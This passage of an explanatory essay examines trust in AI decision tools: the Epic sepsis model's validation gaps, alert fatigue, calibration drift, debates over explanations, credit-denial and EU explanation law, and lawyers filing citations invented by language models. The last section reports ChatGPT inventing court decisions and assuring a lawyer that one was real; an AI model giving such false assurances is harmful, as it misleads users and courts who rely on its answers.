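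Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how success was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can be credited for flagging sepsis that a doctor already suspects, so the Michigan team excluded scores that came after an intervention.

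A later study looked at even earlier scores. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model's figure fell from 87% to 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% before they ordered a blood culture. (Mirugwe describes the 87% as a share of high-risk patients identified, but these look like AUROCs, for which 50% is chance.)

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying the configuration was hypothetical and the threshold low, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

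False alarms alone do not show that a model is poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model raised alerts only for patients with a 12% risk, about seven in eight alerts would be false. To cut false alarms without missing more patients, a model must rank patients by risk more accurately.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with each version's threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area.

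| Version and setting | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, untuned, Boston area | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version ranks patients better, but most of its alerts are still false. The threshold that flagged 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases or raise far more alerts than it expected.

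The AUROCs in the table also overstate how well the model works for a nurse on the ward. Tuttle and colleagues first used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUROC was 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts. Tuning may help, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 in a similar analysis with a 12-hour window.

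### What clinicians did about the alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of alerts around each health system's first case of COVID-19. Between the third week before that case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day.

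The pause is a documented case of people ceasing to rely on a system, but its cause is uncertain. The study did not measure how accurate the alerts were. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and many of the extra alerts may have been right. Even correct alerts can be unmanageable for nurses when a ward is short of staff.

The withdrawal did not last. All four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, used version 1 for live alerts until they switched to version 2. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Hospitals' continued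 use of the model is poor evidence that clinicians trust it, because ward nurses do not choose the software.

Response rates come closer to measuring what clinicians do. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that staff at Yale New Haven Health acknowledged 13% of the more than 140,000 alerts the model raised in the first ten months of 2023. AgileMD sells a competing tool, which Yale adopted, so it has an interest in the comparison. But low rates are common. At 14 Ochsner Health hospitals, the share of sepsis alerts that staff acted on rose from 8.7% to 12.2% between March and September 2022. *Alert to Action* places that result in the top tenth of Epic's users.

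A low response rate may be appropriate. If 12% of alerts are right, staff who act on 12% of them could be choosing all the right ones or only wrong ones. These figures cannot show which, because they combine responses to right and wrong alerts.

Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed ten doctors and nurses in Chicago who used version 1. Six viewed it positively, two were neutral and two viewed it negatively. All five who saw it once a day or less were positive, but only one of the five who saw it several times a day was. Clinicians complained that the reasons for alerts were unclear, which made it harder for nurses to discuss patients with doctors. They said they dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, interrupted urgent work, or concerned a patient who was already being evaluated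 for sepsis or treated by another team. They did not cite the missing explanations as a reason for dismissing alerts, though the group was small.

No comparable hospital ran a well-calibrated version of the model, or one that gave clear reasons for its alerts, at the same time. So the records cannot show how much poor calibration or missing explanations contributed to ignored alerts. They may also be unrepresentative, because most come from large health systems that chose to test the model and publish the results.

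### Calibration drift

A model that is well calibrated at launch can become miscalibrated without being changed, which is called calibration drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives several causes. Patients get older, treatments improve, and hospitals change how they measure and record things. A model's predicted risks can also look too high because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted.

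A clear example is EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. The record covers 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Average predicted risk | Observed mortality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

Patients were older by the end, so the model predicted more deaths, but fewer patients died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

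A model can still rank people correctly after drift because drift often changes everyone's risk in the same direction. Suppose the economy improves and the odds of default fall to a third for all of the invented bank's applicants. The model still puts them in the right order, so a bank that monitored only AUROC would not notice the change. But the riskiest 20, whose corrected score was 65%, now have a risk of 38%, and the lender with the 45% threshold would go on refusing them.

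Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The study measured calibration by fitting

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the predicted risk and f is the observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. One of the four systems predicted sepsis:

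| | AUROC | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 60% corresponded to an actual risk of 60% before launch but 47% after six months of use. The AUROC barely changed over those six months.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before ranking ability. This conclusion fits three of the systems better than the fourth, which analysed scans. That system's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, while its calibration slope still differed from 1 by no more than the margin of error.

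Hospitals often learn outcomes too late to catch such changes quickly. The delay was 3 to 14 days for the sepsis system and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic system. Kopanitsa therefore looked for signals that are available immediately. Calibration tended to be worse when more of a model's inputs were missing or arrived late, but it had little relation to changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics. These are associations at one organisation, but missing inputs are easy to count.

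In the two systems that logged clinicians' responses to alerts, poor calibration was measurable but had no reliable association with how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode the alerts. The logs contained no clear sign that clinicians were reacting to it.

An early warning can also be a false alarm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to pick out chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, monitoring software detected a shift in the results of one blood test that the model used. In a simulation, the shift changed the predicted risk after 18 months by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The paper treats this as a warning of clinically meaningful errors, but changes that small would alter few decisions.

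Recalibration is the usual remedy, and a model may need it repeatedly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023. Its monitoring procedure recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times. For deaths and pneumonia, this stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy.

### What should earn clinicians' trust

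In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation instead of explanations of individual predictions. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it does not show what the model found there, and doctors may assume it found what they expected to see. Doctors already prescribe treatments such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Ghassemi and colleagues still see a use for explanations in finding faults in a model. The experiment in which biased models misled clinicians despite image explanations gives their view some support.

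Others regard explanation as a condition of trust. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, found that clinicians wanted to know why the system flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act. They also have to justify their decisions to patients, and an accuracy figure does not help with that. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against the need for explanations. One argument for them is the worry that patients who distrust an opaque system will withhold sensitive information. The opposing argument is that clinicians can do without the reasons for each output if they are satisfied that the system is accurate and reliable.

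The two sides are partly answering different questions. Validation helps a hospital decide whether to buy a model. A doctor with one patient wants to know whether this prediction has missed something, and she cannot learn that from an average over thousands of other patients. The European Society for Organ Transplantation takes a middle position in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), basing trust on performance while accepting that attributions can be useful but have limits.

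Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a contract of stated limits, building on the idea that people trust a system to do a specific thing. It has three promises:

- **Reliability:** the model's probabilities match outcomes.
- **Scope and equity:** the developer states which patients the model is for and shows that it works across groups of them.
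- **Shift and uncertainty:** the model becomes less confident, or defers to a person, when cases differ from its training data.

The developer supplies evidence for each promise and the health system verifies it. For instance, if calibration error rises materially above its level at launch, the hospital has to investigate, recalibrate the model or perhaps suspend it. The contract does not determine who pays for harm.

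The proposal's main advantage is that it requires someone to act when a promise fails. After the Michigan test, nothing required hospitals to retune the Epic model or switch it off. Kelly writes that "validation governs deployment". That is a reasonable rule, but it does not describe what happened with version 1.

The details of Kelly's proposed contract need work. Kelly proposes checks once a year and whenever the model or the patients change, but Kopanitsa's sepsis system drifted within six months, and the drift mainly tracked missing and late data. Kelly also suggests defining a breach as a statistically significant rise in calibration error. By that test, a large hospital would flag trivial rises, while a small clinic might miss a serious one. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on how to define the outcome, since Epic and the Michigan team got very different results by defining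 sepsis differently. Kelly illustrates the contract with an imagined case, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on trust.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Citing an internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

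For the applicant with the cleared debt, "unpaid debt on file" would satisfy the law and also lead him to the mistake.

The commentary to Regulation B allows lenders to use more than one method to identify the principal reasons for denying credit. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These comparisons can put different reasons at the top of the denial letter. Feature attribution involves the same choice of baseline.

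The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the nearest item from a sample form if that item is not the real reason. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on this guidance. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to end liability under Regulation B for neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group, but left that duty in place.

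The best-known complaint about an opaque credit model concerned the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and customer service staff could not explain them. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

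New York's Department of Financial Services published the findings of its investigation in March 2021. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their money could still get different credit limits, because the bank assessed each person's own income, debts and credit history. But the Department faulted the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and concluded that these had damaged consumers' trust.

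This is one of the clearest records of a loss of trust in which missing explanations played a part, although the suspicion of unlawful bias behind it turned out to be unfounded. The record does not show how many customers lost trust or whether they stopped using the card. The public accusation may also have influenced people who had no complaint of their own. An earlier explanation might not have reassured everyone. A woman who had a thin credit history in her own name because she had long used her husband's credit card might understand the reason and still think it unfair.

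### Explanations under European law

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk.

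The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

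That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. The hypothetical bank could comply by telling the applicant what his risk would be without the debt. The ruling also implies a test of faithfulness, since the explanation must describe what the company actually did, but it does not prescribe a method for checking this.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

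Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that Article 86 covers. The proposal left the article's own date unchanged, but it would also postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the right in Article 86 has little effect without those rules.

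An organisation with a duty to explain a decision may also lack the evidence to do so. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software and business rules, often controlled by different companies. The company using the system may log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so if a bank refuses an applicant in spring and she asks why in autumn, the bank may be unable to rerun the system that made the decision. It could produce a fluent explanation from the current version, but that explanation would describe a different model.

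### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers who use language models have left an unusually public record of misplaced trust. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

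Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. The database passed 500 cases before the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves, but many also involve lawyers.

Sanctions range from warnings to five-figure payments. In May 2025, two law firms in a California insurance dispute had to pay about $31,000. In July, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prison case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had evidently failed to deter others.

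Lawyers do not appear to have abandoned the tools in response. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share who said they used AI at work rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, the first full year after the *Mata* fine. Some may have become more careful, for example by checking every citation in a legal database. That would be a sensible loss of trust in one kind of output, but a survey of overall use would not show it.

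The number of cases is a poor measure of how often lawyers rely on false citations. If three times as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the total would still rise by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for such errors, which raises the count even if the errors become no more common. The database includes only filings in which someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. A lawyer who finds the false citation before filing leaves no public record, so the count omits the people most likely to have learned when to distrust the model.
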